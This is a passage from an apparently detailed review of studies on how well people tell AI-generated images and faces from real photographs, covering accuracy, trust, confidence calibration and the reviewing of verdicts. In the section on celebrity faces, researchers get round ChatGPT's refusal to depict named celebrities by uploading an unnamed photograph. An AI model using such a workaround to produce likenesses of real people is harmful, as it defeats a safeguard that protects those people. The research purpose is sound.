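Synthetic faces were slightly more average than real ones. But when Ivory and Nightingale split the faces into 24 groups by source, gender and ethnicity, the more average faces were no harder or easier to classify within any group. Their measure covers only the geometry of a face, so a viewer's sense of what looks typical could still matter. Skin is a more likely cue. In the experiment on faces and voices, Ivory and colleagues asked about eight features, and only reliance on smooth skin was associated with higher accuracy.

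### Faces that people know

Experiments with invented faces test only whether a synthetic picture looks like a photograph. A synthetic picture of someone familiar must also look like that person, which might give viewers a second way to detect it. Kramer and colleagues tested this with 100 celebrities, mostly Hollywood actors. ChatGPT refused to depict celebrities by name, so the researchers uploaded a photograph without naming the person and asked for the same person in a different pose. When the model still refused, as it did with Tom Hanks, they chose someone else.

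The 115 participants scored 52%, and knowing the face well helped in a lopsided way. Participants rated their familiarity with each celebrity from 1 to 7. The researchers' statistical model gives these estimates for the two ends of the scale:

| Familiarity | Real photographs accepted | Synthetic pictures caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | 59% | 34% |
| Highest | 79% | 29% |

Familiarity made people much better at accepting genuine photographs and, if anything, slightly worse at catching fakes. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d′) rises slightly, from about −0.2 to 0.25, while the bias towards answering "real" (c) rises from about 0.3 to 0.7. A plausible reason is that people have seen a famous face in many lights and at many ages, so they accept variation in how it looks, including a good synthetic likeness.

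Reference pictures had a larger effect. In a version taken by 127 other people, with a labelled genuine photograph on either side of the image, the estimated hit rate rose from 32% to 56%, while accuracy on real photographs fell from 70% to 62%. Part of the gain came from a greater tendency to call images fake, but people also distinguished real from fake better, with d′ rising from 0.10 to 0.46. Even the people who knew the celebrity best would have had a balanced accuracy of only about 63% with the two reference photographs. This matters where a victim's acquaintances, or a jury shown comparison photographs, are expected to recognise a fake likeness by eye.

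### Realism and trust

Nightingale and Farid also asked 223 other people to rate how trustworthy the faces looked, from 1 to 7. Synthetic faces averaged 4.82 and real ones 4.48. When McGuire and colleagues repeated this with the Firefly faces included, the averages were 4.03 for real faces, 4.36 for StyleGAN2 and 4.70 for Firefly.

The gap between real and StyleGAN2 faces is practically the same in both experiments, 0.34 and 0.33 points, but both averages fell by about 0.45 points. Raters may have grown more wary, or the more appealing Firefly faces may have made the others look worse by comparison. The two experiments can't separate these explanations.

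The Firefly faces seemed the least realistic of the synthetic ones but earned the most trust. McGuire suggests that the two judgments rely on different psychological mechanisms. Attractiveness may be a simpler explanation. Generated faces tend to be good-looking, and Sulimani and colleagues' participants rated their synthetic faces 4.58 out of 7 for attractiveness, against 3.55 for the real ones. A face that resembles a model in an advertisement could seem both slightly artificial and pleasant. Ivory and Nightingale found that more average faces were more trusted in only some combinations of source, gender and ethnicity, so averageness explains at most part of the effect.

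The differences in trust ratings are a third to two thirds of a point on a seven-point scale, and participants did not have to act on their ratings, for example by lending a stranger money. The experiments do show that poor detection and high trust are separate problems, and that improving detection need not reduce trust.

### Landscapes, food and animals

*As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke et al., 2025) tested 1,276 people on images, silent video, audio and video with sound, in a survey that looked like a social media feed. Accuracy was 49.4% on images, 50.7% on silent video, 53.7% on audio and 54.5% on video with sound. Across all media, people correctly classified 64.6% of authentic items and 38.8% of items with synthetic content. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.09 and a bias (c) of about 0.33, so people's tendency to answer "real" was much stronger than their ability to tell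 the difference.

Accuracy on images varied with the subject, from 46.6% on human faces to 49.9% on food, 51.7% on animals and 54.7% on landscapes. Cooke and colleagues suggest that people take in a face as a whole but recognise other objects by their parts, so a faulty part is easier to notice in those objects. Participants who said they knew a lot about synthetic media scored about the same overall as those who had never heard of it (51.9% and 51.1%).

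Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025), in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, used images without people. They selected the images and showed 104 German-speaking adults 25 photographs from free stock sites and 25 synthetic images of landscapes, buildings and interiors. The synthetic images came from five generators with openly available models, five from each. Participants correctly identified 63.7% of the synthetic images overall, but only 29% of those from Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1-dev.

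Since every generator supplied the same number of images, the other four must have averaged about 72%. One of them, FLUX.1-schnell, came from the same company, so the maker's name alone is a poor guide to how easily people can spot an image. The 29% figure is unreliable because it rests on five pictures. Replacing one that 29% of people caught with one that 90% caught would have raised the figure by 12 points. The hit rates are also a poor measure of skill without a false alarm rate.

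The participants were recruited through professional networks, social media and research newsletters, so they were probably more interested in the subject than the average adult. Older participants identified fewer synthetic images, while education, media work, photo editing experience and use of AI tools made no significant difference.

### Why the scores range so widely

Subject matter alone explains little about how hard images are to judge. Cooke and colleagues found faces the hardest kind of image. But in an experiment by Lu and colleagues (2023), cited by Högemann and colleagues, images of people were easier than other images. The 50 participants scored about 64% on images of men and 66% on images of women, but 56.5% on landscapes and 50.8% on other objects. Högemann and colleagues also note that synthetic people often have distorted hands or asymmetrical faces. A picture of a whole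 person leaves more room for such mistakes than a cropped portrait, so experiments on "faces" and on "people" may be quite different tests.

How easily people recognize synthetic faces depends heavily on the generator, but newer generators don't always produce faces that are harder to detect. Participants in early studies could often spot images from generators that came before StyleGAN, and the review *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that viewers found these easier to tell from real faces than StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 images. Some faces from the diffusion models that followed were easier to identify again, at least among Flickr portraits. Differences in generator quality may also affect how well people detect synthetic audio. In the survey by Frank and colleagues, Germans scored 59% on audio, while Americans and Chinese scored 51% and 52%. The researchers suspect that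 the German synthetic voices were worse, because they sounded more robotic and noisier.

The choice of images can raise or lower scores. Nightingale and Farid, and McGuire and colleagues, made their tests harder by removing pictures with visible flaws. Glossy fakes stand out among real snapshots, but the polished photographs that stock sites favour may look synthetic to a suspicious viewer, so pairing them with synthetic snapshots could push scores below 50%.

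If nothing visible distinguished the synthetic images from the real ones, people would score 50%. They can do worse only if the two sets differ in some way that people notice and misinterpret. Kramer and colleagues' 43% therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT's faces were undetectable. A viewer who learned to interpret the difference correctly could in principle have reversed their answers and scored 57%.

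Who takes part also affects the results, but the experiments above differ in so many other ways that it is hard to say by how much. Ability with one medium also seems to carry over poorly to another. In the experiment by Ivory and colleagues, the same people scored 65.5% on faces and 54.0% on cloned voices, and their face scores explained about 2% of the variation in their voice scores. The relationship narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers estimate that confirming an effect this small would take 387 participants. Skill at spotting fake portraits is therefore weak grounds for choosing someone to check recordings.

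### What the laboratory leaves out

Cooke and colleagues came closest to imitating ordinary browsing, but they left captions, likes, comments and any means of checking a source out of their feed because they wanted to measure what people can perceive. Outside the laboratory, a caption might expose a fake by making an implausible claim, or make it more believable by linking it to a real event. The experiments measure people's accuracy when they see only the image, which could be higher or lower than their accuracy when they also know who posted it and why.

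Cooke and colleagues suspect that conditions resembling an online feed lowered their participants' scores, since earlier studies of video and audio had mostly found higher ones. Their image score is close to those in other image studies, so there is little sign of this effect for still pictures. Their test items also differed from those in the earlier studies, and separating the two causes would require an experiment that showed the same images under both sets of conditions.

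Ivory and colleagues showed each face for 2.75 seconds, and their participants still did better than those in several studies with unlimited viewing. The researchers suggest that people detect synthetic faces mainly through quick perception, and that long scrutiny may add little. But their participants were looking for signs of AI. Someone who sees a picture in a feed for the same few seconds may be reading the text beside it or thinking about something else.

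Ivory and colleagues, like Kramer and colleagues, excluded participants using phones, although many people see most of their images on a phone. Cooke and colleagues cite research finding that people put less mental effort into what they see on smartphones.

Participants in these experiments also make a narrower decision than people face in daily life. They have to label every image "real" or "synthetic", while a person looking at a dating profile decides whether to reply. McGuire and colleagues' results suggest that one decision may not predict the other, since viewers found Firefly's faces less realistic but trusted them more. A detection rate of 57% therefore does not mean that 57% of people would turn a fraudster away.

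## Public quizzes and the trend across image generators

Researchers who recruit participants seldom test more than a few thousand people. A quiz on a public website can collect hundreds of thousands of answers, which lets researchers compare individual images, kinds of scene and generators in far more detail. But players choose whether to take part and when to stop, and the researchers may know nothing about them, not even their age.

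### Microsoft's "Real or Not" quiz

"Real or Not" is an online game from Microsoft. Each round shows 15 randomly selected images, according to TechSpot. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 judgments by more than 12,500 players and found that 62% were correct. The average player judged about 22 images. According to PC Gamer, the pool included 350 real photographs and 700 images from diffusion models such as DALL·E 3, Stable Diffusion 3 and Midjourney v6. It also included some GAN images.

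PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images from Real* (2025) reports that players identified 63% of the synthetic images correctly, which is close to their overall score. They must therefore have got 60% or 61% of the real photographs right, which implies a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6 and almost no bias (c). Cooke and colleagues' respondents, who judged items in a mock social media feed, leaned clearly towards answering "real". People who open a game about spotting fakes are probably more suspicious from the start.

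The two studies also differ on which subjects are hard. Microsoft's players scored 65% on pictures of people and 59% on landscapes, whereas Cooke and colleagues found faces hardest and landscapes easiest. Both teams explained their result by the way people see faces, and Microsoft's team, Roca and colleagues, cited an innate ability to recognise them. Neither explanation can be complete if the order reverses from one set of pictures to another, and the choice of pictures seems a likelier cause.

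GAN images were the hardest synthetic images to spot, although GANs are the older technology. Players missed 55% of them. TechSpot lists two kinds of especially convincing fake: GAN pictures that showed only a face, and real photographs that a generator had partly altered (inpainting). Much of an inpainted picture comes from a camera, so a viewer who checks its overall look will find little wrong. Roca and colleagues attributed the success of the GAN images to training data and warned against treating a picture's look as a product of the model's architecture. That fits the laboratory results for StyleGAN2 faces.

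Quiz players had some of their lowest scores on real photographs. Windows Central's *Only slightly better than a coin flip* mentions real photographs whose unusual lighting looked wrong to players.

### What made images harder in Kamali and colleagues' test

The largest of these tests ran on a public website from February to August 2024. Kamali and colleagues report a total of 749,828 judgments by 50,444 people on 1,083 images, which the researchers added and withdrew during the test. In the main phase, 37,568 players made 539,749 judgments on 450 synthetic images and 149 real photographs, all showing people. Players correctly identified 76% of the synthetic images and 74% of the real ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.35.

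Including the 68 easy synthetic images that the researchers left out would raise the 76% to about 79%. Players also learned the right answer after each image, so some may have improved as they went.

The researchers sorted the images by how much was going on in them:

| Scene | Accuracy on synthetic images | Accuracy on real images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Portrait | 72.7% | 71.1% |
| One person, full body | 77.2% | 75.5% |
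| Posed group | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Candid group | 73.4% | 74.8% |

Kamali and colleagues conclude that people are more accurate when the scene is more complex. The averages only partly support this, because candid groups, which they rank as the most complex, were barely easier than portraits. The pattern is clearer in the hardest tenth of images, which included 16% of the synthetic portraits but only 3% of the posed groups. A portrait has a simple pose and often a blurred background, so the generator has fewer chances to make a mistake. Real portraits are also hard to judge, partly because many photographers retouch them.

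The researchers distinguish five kinds of visible flaw. Anatomical flaws include extra fingers and merged bodies. Stylistic flaws include waxy skin and the look of a film still. Functional flaws are objects that could not work, such as a guitar with slack strings or a backpack strap that melts into a jacket. The other two kinds are violations of physics, such as shadows that point in different directions, and socially implausible scenes, such as swimwear at a funeral.

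Several of the researchers then marked the flaws in the 218 synthetic images that fewer than 80% of players had caught. Functional flaws appeared in 59% of them, anatomical flaws in 51% and stylistic flaws in 39%. An AI model sorted the 34,675 comments players wrote to explain their answers, and 61% mentioned anatomy while only 21% mentioned functional flaws. The comments also cover easier images, where bad hands may have been more common, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Still, many players seem to have focused on anatomy, such as hands, when the flaw was in an object, such as a tennis racket.

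The kind of flaw made almost no difference to average accuracy, which was 64% or 65% for each of the three common kinds. How visible the flaw was mattered more. While 84% of players recognized an image of three students with malformed fingers as synthetic, only 54% recognized a picture of a lopsided racket with loose strings.

Longer viewing improved accuracy more on synthetic images than on real photographs, where accuracy levelled off at 77% after about five seconds. Between one second and unlimited viewing time, accuracy rose 18% on images with functional flaws and 11% on images with anatomical or stylistic flaws. For one synthetic image, the share of players who identified it as fake rose from 27% at one second to 70% at twenty seconds. Even with unlimited time, players did no better than guessing on 17% of the synthetic images.

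**Human selection.** When the researchers reran 39 of their prompts at least 11 times each, their original hand-picked images were harder to identify as synthetic than the new ones, by an average of 7.8 percentage points for Midjourney, 16.9 for Stable Diffusion and 19.0 for Firefly. But in 21 of the 39 cases, the most convincing new image was at least as hard to identify as the original. A forger using the 2024 generators could therefore often match the researchers' images with about a dozen attempts and some judgement about which one to keep.

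Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, found this somewhat reassuring. He told Kellogg Insight, published by his university's business school, that most AI images were not photorealistic and that he did not expect a flood of photorealistic ones in 2025. Newer generators have weakened this argument. In Tan and colleagues' test, lay people caught just under half of the images from Gemini 3 Pro Image, even though nobody had hand-picked the images.

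### Have people got worse as generators improved?

*People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* (Das, Epoch AI) reports that US adults identify images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. Das calls 54% close to chance, which is right if the figure averages over real and synthetic images. If it is a hit rate, meaning the share of synthetic images caught, whether it is close to chance depends on how often people wrongly flag real images. Someone who catches 54% of synthetic images and wrongly flags 25% of real ones has a d′ of about 0.8, which is weak but well above guessing. Either way, a fall of 17 points is large.

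Two studies tested people on images from different versions of Midjourney. Pavão's 165 players completed 233 sessions of 20 images each. They correctly identified 51.8% of the synthetic pictures of men and women, made with Midjourney v7, and 55.8% of the real photographs, which he drew from a large collection of captioned web images. Kamali and colleagues' players had identified 76% of portraits made with Midjourney V5 and V6.

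Both teams hand-picked their synthetic images and relied on volunteers, so improvement in the generator probably explains much of the 24-point gap, though perhaps not all of it. Pavão kept the most realistic of several attempts at each prompt, while Kamali and colleagues kept images that did not look synthetic at first glance, a lower bar. The pictures also showed different scenes.

Across studies by different teams, people's ability to spot synthetic images doesn't decline steadily over time. In *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), people recognised 66.9% of real photographs and 55.8% of synthetic images, a d′ of about 0.6, which is less than half of what Kamali and colleagues found a year later. Differences in pictures and participants can easily hide or create a trend, so comparisons within one population are more informative. The survey company Conjointly questioned US adults in June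 2023 and again in October 2024, when it had 310 respondents. In its *Can consumers spot AI and real photos in 2024?*, the share who got at least 70% of the images right dropped significantly between the two surveys. A vendor's survey of this size adds only a little evidence, but the drop is consistent with Das's figures.

In CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* (2026), an AI expert says that distorted fingers, unnatural eyes and other obvious flaws have largely disappeared. If so, checking anatomy, which most of Kamali and colleagues' commenters relied on, no longer helps much.

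### A portrait test in which people did well

One recent test doesn't fit this pattern. Between August 2025 and January 2026, Kim and Kim's participants judged portraits from July 2025 generators and got 85% right on average, with a median of 90%. The table shows their result beside the others, with d′ calculated from the average rates.

| Test | Generators | Correct on synthetic images | Correct on real images | d′ |
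| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roca and colleagues | Several, including DALL·E 3 and Midjourney v6 | 63% | about 61% | about 0.6 |
| Kamali and colleagues | Midjourney V5 and V6, Firefly, Stable Diffusion | 76% | 74% | 1.35 |
| Pavão | Midjourney v7 | 52% | 56% | 0.2 |
| Kim and Kim | ChatGPT-4o, Imagen 3 | 85% | 86% | 2.1 |

One hypothesis is that participants recognized the synthetic portraits by their style. All 70 real photographs came from FFHQ, a 2019 dataset, and all 140 synthetic portraits came from two generators, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Each generator received a real portrait, wrote a prompt to recreate it and made a picture from that prompt. This matches the subject of each portrait closely, but any consistent way a generator renders skin or light will appear across its pictures. The practice portraits included one from each generator, so participants had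 a chance to learn both styles before the test.

Kim and Kim did not test this explanation, but their questionnaire gives it some support. About two thirds of participants ticked "painting-like" as a clue they had used, more than for any other clue. Among phone users, those who relied on texture scored four points higher than those who didn't, after adjustment for age, sex and other clues. That gap is much smaller than the 35 points by which scores exceeded chance, but it would be small if nearly everyone could see the difference in style, whether or not they named it in the questionnaire. The real photographs alone can't explain the 85%, because people got only 43% right when Kramer and colleagues set hand-edited ChatGPT faces against FFHQ portraits.

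Kim and Kim suggest another possibility, that people have adapted as they have seen more AI images. Phone users who reported more exposure to such images scored higher, though the correlation was weak (0.25). They call the idea inferential because they tested people only once. Pavão's players, tested at about the same time, barely beat guessing, even though he thinks they were unusually familiar with AI or digital media. His result counts against adaptation as a general explanation.

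Detection rates within the test also varied by generator. Phone users caught 88.3% of the Imagen 3 portraits and 79.9% of the ChatGPT-4o ones, and people on computers showed a similar gap. An experiment that mixed the same synthetic portraits with recent phone pictures and stock photographs, and added generators that participants had not practised on, would show how much of the 85% depends on style. Until then, the figure is weak evidence of how people would do with synthetic portraits in general, including the set that Kim, Kim and colleagues later reused to test vision-language models.

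### Luck, age and the mix of images

Scores for individual images are more reliable when many people judge each image. Kamali and colleagues collected about 900 judgments per image in their main phase, enough to estimate each image's score to within about three percentage points. Accuracy ranged from 32% to 99% for synthetic images and from 28% to 92% for real ones, and almost none of that spread is due to chance. Pavão's scores ranged from 26% to 87%, but he had only about 39 judgments per image. If all 120 of his images had been equally hard, chance alone would have spread the scores from roughly 34% to 74%.

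Scores for individual players are much less dependable, because most people answer only a few questions. The Windows Central writer got a below-average 7 out of 15 (47%) on the Microsoft quiz, but a player of exactly average ability would score that low or lower in about one round in six. High scores can mislead too. Among the players who judged at least ten of Kamali and colleagues' images, 34% got nine or ten of the first ten right, compared with about 1% expected from guessing. But if every player had a 79% chance of judging each image correctly, 35% would have scored that well, so the result doesn't show that a third of them have special talent.

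The average score on a public quiz depends on who takes it. Kim and Kim recruited through online communities and social media and rewarded players with a joke title and a picture. Accuracy fell by 0.61 points per year of age among phone users and by 0.23 points among computer users. At those rates, a 40-year age difference would lower a phone user's score by about 24 points and a computer user's by about 9. A phone sample that was ten years older on average would have scored around six points lower on the same portraits.

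Players also partly choose how long they look at each image. Pavão found that quick answers were close to random and slow ones were more often right, and concluded that careful inspection helps. But Kim and Kim's participants, who also set their own pace, were faster when they correctly identified a synthetic portrait than when they correctly identified a real one. An obvious fake takes little time to spot, so self-chosen viewing times reflect the difficulty of the image as well as any effect of looking longer. Kamali and colleagues assigned viewing times at random, so their study is better evidence that looking longer helps.

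Quiz designers also decide how many of the images are synthetic. If Microsoft's quiz had been equally likely to show each of its 350 real photographs and 700 diffusion images, someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored 67%, five points more than the actual players. Kim and Kim showed every participant ten real and ten synthetic portraits. Participants were about 5.9 times as likely to call a synthetic portrait synthetic as to call a real one synthetic (the likelihood ratio), so a verdict of "synthetic" was right about 86% of the time. If 1% of the portraits had been synthetic, that verdict would have been right about 6% of the time at the same error rates.

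## Confidence and accuracy

People who handle thousands of images cannot examine each one closely. They could recheck only the verdicts that viewers doubt, but this helps only if those verdicts are wrong more often. Some experiments found that they are, while others found hardly any connection between confidence and accuracy. In one experiment, the most confident people made the most mistakes on synthetic faces.

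These experiments did not all ask the same thing. Three questions are easy to confuse:

- Do people overrate their skill? The test is whether average confidence exceeds average accuracy.
- Are confident people better at the task than hesitant people?
- Are a person's surer answers right more often than the same person's less sure ones?

A person can be overconfident and still be more confident when they are more likely to be right. Suppose someone feels 95% sure about some images and gets 80% of them right, and feels 80% sure about others and gets 60% right. This person is overconfident about both groups, but their confidence is a good guide to which images need a second look.

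### Turning a rating into a probability

Confidence and accuracy need the same units before anyone can compare them. Tan and colleagues converted each rating c on their 7-point scale into a predicted accuracy:

predicted accuracy = 0.5 + (c − 1) ÷ 12

Participants rated their confidence from 1 ("guessing") to 7 ("completely certain"). On a percentage scale, 1 corresponds to 50% and 7 to 100%, with each step adding about 8 points. The average rating was 5.18, or 85%, while participants' accuracy was 64.8%.

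Calibration error summarises such gaps in one number. Researchers group the answers by rating, take the absolute gap between predicted and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving more weight to ratings that people used more often. A perfectly calibrated judge scores 0. Tan and colleagues' participants scored 0.20, and the vision-language models that judged the same pictures did worse, at 0.32 to 0.54. Participants were right 82% of the time when they gave a 7 and about 30% of the time when they gave a 2, compared with predicted accuracies of 100% and 58%.

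Average confidence exceeded average accuracy by 20 points, which equals the calibration error. If people had been overconfident at some ratings and underconfident at others, the gaps would have partly cancelled in the difference between the averages but not in the calibration error. People must therefore have been overconfident at practically every rating.

The size of the calibration error depends on how the ratings are converted to percentages, since participants didn't give percentages themselves. If a 7 had meant "80% sure", the average rating would convert to 71%, only 6 percentage points above the actual accuracy. Tan and colleagues' conversion is the natural one given the label "completely certain", but a calibration error based on a verbal scale is still a rough figure.

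How well confidence ranks the answers doesn't depend on the conversion. Tan and colleagues combined each verdict with its confidence rating into a single "looks synthetic" score, from a confident "real" to a confident "synthetic". A randomly chosen synthetic image scored higher than a randomly chosen real one 69% of the time. With the verdicts alone, and ties split evenly, the figure would be 64.8%, so the ratings added about four points. Under signal detection theory, viewers with the participants' sensitivity (d′) of 0.76 could reach at most about 70%. The participants' ratings therefore captured nearly all the information the participants had, even though the ratings were much too high.

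### Do people overrate their skill?

When people rate their confidence image by image, they usually overestimate their accuracy. In *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022) showed 280 people 20 faces each, drawn from 50 FFHQ photographs and 50 unselected StyleGAN2 images. One group had no help, and three others first saw examples of synthetic faces or a list of typical flaws. Accuracy ranged from 60% to 64% across the groups. Average confidence was 6.8 on a nine-point scale, or about 86% under a conversion like Tan and colleagues'.

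Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021), in *Fooled twice*, found the same with video. Participants watched eight genuine clips and eight deepfakes and rated their confidence in each answer. According to Bray and colleagues' summary, 57.6% of the answers were correct. Participants knew that half of the clips were genuine but judged 67% of all the clips to be genuine, which implies that they caught only about 40% of the deepfakes. Neither a cash incentive nor a text about the dangers of deepfakes improved their accuracy.

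People were nearly as confident about clips that most of them misjudged as about clips that most of them judged correctly. Accuracy ranged from 46.7% on the hardest clip to 77.6% on the easiest, but average confidence stayed between 73.7% and 82.5%.

People sound more modest when they describe their ability in general. *Почти половина россиян не может отличить контент ИИ от реальности*, a 2026 article from the Tatarstan news agency Tatar-inform, reports that 46% of Russians say they can't tell real images, audio and video from AI-made content. In Conjointly's *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?*, a September 2025 survey of 301 US adults, 42% felt confident or extremely confident. Conjointly calls this high, but more than half of respondents were less confident than that. Neither survey shows whether the people who doubted their ability were actually worse at the task, and someone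 who admits to being a poor judge in general may still feel sure about a particular picture.

### When the most confident people do worst

Miller and colleagues first reanalysed Nightingale and Farid's data by ethnic group. Viewers had judged 69.5% of the synthetic white faces to be real, but only 52.2% of the real white faces. For other faces the figures were 50.5% and 51.3%, so there was no hyperrealism. Miller and colleagues attribute the difference to StyleGAN2's training photographs, about 69% of which showed white people.

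They then showed the white faces to 124 new participants, all white US residents. Each participant judged 50 synthetic and 50 real faces and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after every answer. Participants judged 65.9% of the synthetic faces to be real, compared with 51.1% of the real ones, which gave a d′ of −0.49. The three faces most often judged real were all synthetic.

More confident participants made more errors on synthetic faces (a correlation of 0.39). Miller and colleagues describe this as a Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the least skilled people overrate themselves most. But more confident participants also made fewer errors on real faces (−0.24). Answering "real" is wrong for a synthetic face and right for a real one, so both correlations mean that confident people gave that answer more often, which is not quite the same as being worse at telling the faces apart. Bray and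 colleagues found a similar pattern within people's answers. Participants who had no help rated their confidence at 7.2 when they called a face real and 5.9 when they called it synthetic.

The better evidence that people lacked insight comes from a measure called meta-d′, which estimates how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, whether the person tends to give high ratings or low ones. A positive value means that they were surer when they were right, and a negative value means that they were surer when they were wrong. Miller and colleagues divided the participants by both measures:

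| | Surer when right | Surer when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Told the faces apart correctly (d′ above 0) | 18% | 8% |
| Had the faces the wrong way round (d′ below 0) | 23% | 51% |

About 69% of the people in each row fall into the cell that matches their skill, meaning that good judges are surer when right and backwards judges are surer when wrong. This is what we would expect if confidence reflects how strong the evidence feels. Most people in the bottom right cell may have been good at sensing which faces gave them strong evidence but misunderstood what that evidence meant.

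### How a good cue leads to a confident mistake

To find out what people were misreading, Miller and colleagues asked 610 other participants to rate the same faces without telling them that some were synthetic. Each participant rated one of 14 qualities, such as symmetry, attractiveness or how memorable the face was. They analysed the ratings with a lens model, which shows separately whether each quality differs between synthetic and real faces and how viewers use it when they decide.

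StyleGAN2's faces were better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable than the real ones, but viewers took these qualities as signs of a real person. Proportions misled them most. Viewers interpreted symmetry, attractiveness and consistent lighting correctly, but these cues had a smaller combined effect. Viewers did not use averageness, although the synthetic faces were more average. This fits Ivory and Nightingale's later finding that averageness did not affect how easily people classified faces.

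Signal detection theory shows why misreading a cue leads to overconfident errors. When half of the images are synthetic and a viewer's cut-off lies midway between the two bell curves,

chance of being right = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d′s))

where s is how far the evidence lies from the cut-off, in standard deviations. Evidence at the cut-off itself gives a 50% chance whatever the viewer's d′. For a viewer with a d′ of 0.76, like Tan and colleagues' participants, evidence two standard deviations away gives an 82% chance of being right. For a viewer with Miller and colleagues' d′ of −0.49, the same strength of evidence gives only 27%. A very well-proportioned face feels like an easy case to this viewer, who confidently calls it real and is usually wrong. With a less regular face the viewer hesitates and does about as well as guessing.

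A machine-learning classifier given the 14 ratings identified 188 of the 200 faces correctly, or 94%. Ordinary people could therefore see the useful information, but this doesn't show that any one of them could have scored 94%, because each rating was an average over 20 or more people. The result also applies only to StyleGAN2's faces. Macdonald (2026) reports in *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* that later training on the right facial cues nearly doubled people's accuracy.

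### Why the results conflict

*Is this real?* cites Bray and colleagues and Miller and colleagues as evidence of overconfidence. Both teams found it, but their results differed on whether more confident answers were more accurate. Both used StyleGAN2 faces and FFHQ photographs, so the generator can't explain the difference.

The choice of faces probably explains why the studies' results differ. Miller and colleagues used only white faces, from a set that Nightingale and Farid had already screened for obvious flaws. Bray and colleagues used whatever StyleGAN2 produced, including faces with mismatched earrings. People who gave such earrings as their reason for calling a face synthetic were right about eight times for every false alarm. Viewers interpreted some of the visible flaws correctly, and their d′, a measure of how well they told synthetic faces from real ones, was about 0.6.

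| Experiment | Synthetic images | d′ | Are confident people better? | Are surer answers better? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miller and colleagues | White StyleGAN2 faces without obvious flaws | −0.49 | Worse on synthetic faces, better on real ones | Worse for 59% of people |
| Bray and colleagues | Unselected StyleGAN2 faces | 0.6 | No sign of it | Slightly better |
| Tan and colleagues | Evidence photographs from six generators | 0.76 | Not tested separately | Better |
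| Kim and Kim | ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 portraits | 2.1 | Yes | Not tested |

The last column changes with d′, as the formula predicts. Bray and colleagues used a statistic called gamma to measure whether each person was more confident when they were right. Gamma is calculated from all pairs of one person's answers in which one was right, the other was wrong and the confidence ratings differed. It is the share of those pairs in which the right answer had the higher rating, minus the share in which the wrong answer did. The average was 0.06 for people who had no help, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and between 0.13 and 0.21 in the other groups.

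These values are low, and Bray and colleagues conclude that confidence was unrelated to accuracy. But a viewer with a d′ of 0.6 would have a gamma of only about 0.2 even if their ratings perfectly reflected the strength of the evidence. The group that read the list of flaws once reached this value, while the unaided group fell short. When viewers can barely tell real from synthetic images, even honest and careful ratings are a poor guide to which answers are right.

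Tan and colleagues' participants could see clearer differences between real and synthetic images, at least for some pictures. They caught 93% of the images from one generator and 48.5% of those from another, so some of their confident answers were probably about fakes that nearly everyone could spot. Their accuracy curve, from 30% to 82%, also pools everyone's answers, so it may partly reflect skilled people giving higher ratings than unskilled ones. The 30% is odd, because the formula never gives less than 50% when d′ is positive. Ratings as low as 2 were probably rare, which would make that figure unreliable, or people may have used them mostly for pictures that misled them.

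Bray and colleagues found no significant correlation between participants' average confidence and their scores. Kim and Kim, who asked about confidence after the last portrait, found that it correlated with score at 0.41 among phone users and 0.27 among computer users, or about 0.38 weighted by group size. The participants' age ranges partly explain the difference, because confidence can correlate more strongly with accuracy when people vary more in ability. Bray and colleagues' participants were 26 on average, and luck alone would produce roughly half of the variation in their scores over 20 images. Kim and Kim's participants ranged from 20 to 69, and among phone users both confidence and accuracy fell with age.

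Age isn't the whole explanation. Kim and Kim found that confidence still predicted accuracy among phone users after they controlled for age, sex, exposure to AI images and the clues people used. Their portraits were also easier to judge, so by the twentieth one people may have had a fair idea of how they were doing. An experiment could separate the effects of age and difficulty by having people of all ages rate their confidence on every image, with images from both easy and hard generators.

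### Using confidence to sort cases

An overseer, meaning someone who checks other people's verdicts, can use reviewers' stated confidence if the reviewers have first judged a trial set of images whose origin is known. The set should resemble the real workload. If accuracy rises with confidence on the trial set, it makes sense to recheck the least confident verdicts first. The overseer can also replace each confidence rating with the accuracy measured at that rating. For reviewers who perform like Tan and colleagues' participants, a "7" would then count as an 82% chance of being correct, not 100%.

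Even if the 82% figure is accurate, it applies only to a particular mix of images. If it held equally for real and synthetic images, a confident verdict of "synthetic" would multiply the odds that an image is synthetic by about 4.6. Where 1% of images are synthetic, that verdict would be right about 4% of the time.

Response time may be a useful second signal of accuracy because it doesn't require people to rate themselves. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, 72% of the fastest fifth of answers were correct, compared with 61% of the slowest fifth, even though the slowest took about two minutes each. As in the self-paced quizzes, hard images probably took longer, so hurrying reviewers would not help.

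Confidence is a poor basis for choosing reviewers. Kim and Kim's correlation of 0.41 means that confidence accounts for about a sixth of the variance in scores, even in a sample with a wide range of skill. Bray and colleagues' results suggest that it may account for none among young adults. Scores on a few dozen images already known to be real or synthetic would be better evidence of a reviewer's skill.

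The main danger in sorting images by confidence is that people don't doubt convincing fakes. In Tan and colleagues' study, 94 of the 146 "Unsure" responses were to real images, although half of all the images were synthetic. A second reviewer who saw only those images would find a smaller proportion of fakes than in the whole collection. Bray and colleagues' unaided participants were surest when they called a face real, so the faces they were less sure about would mostly be ones they already suspected were fake. Anyone looking for missed fakes should therefore also recheck a random sample of the confident "real" verdicts.

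Trial results also go out of date. Reviewers whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy on older images may feel just as sure about newer ones, which people identify much less accurately in Das's figures. An overseer therefore needs to repeat the trial whenever generators improve noticeably.

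## Training, talent and professional experience

An organisation that needs people who can tell real images from synthetic ones can look for natural talent, hire people with relevant experience, or train its existing staff. Researchers have tested each option, mostly with images of faces.

### Super-recognisers

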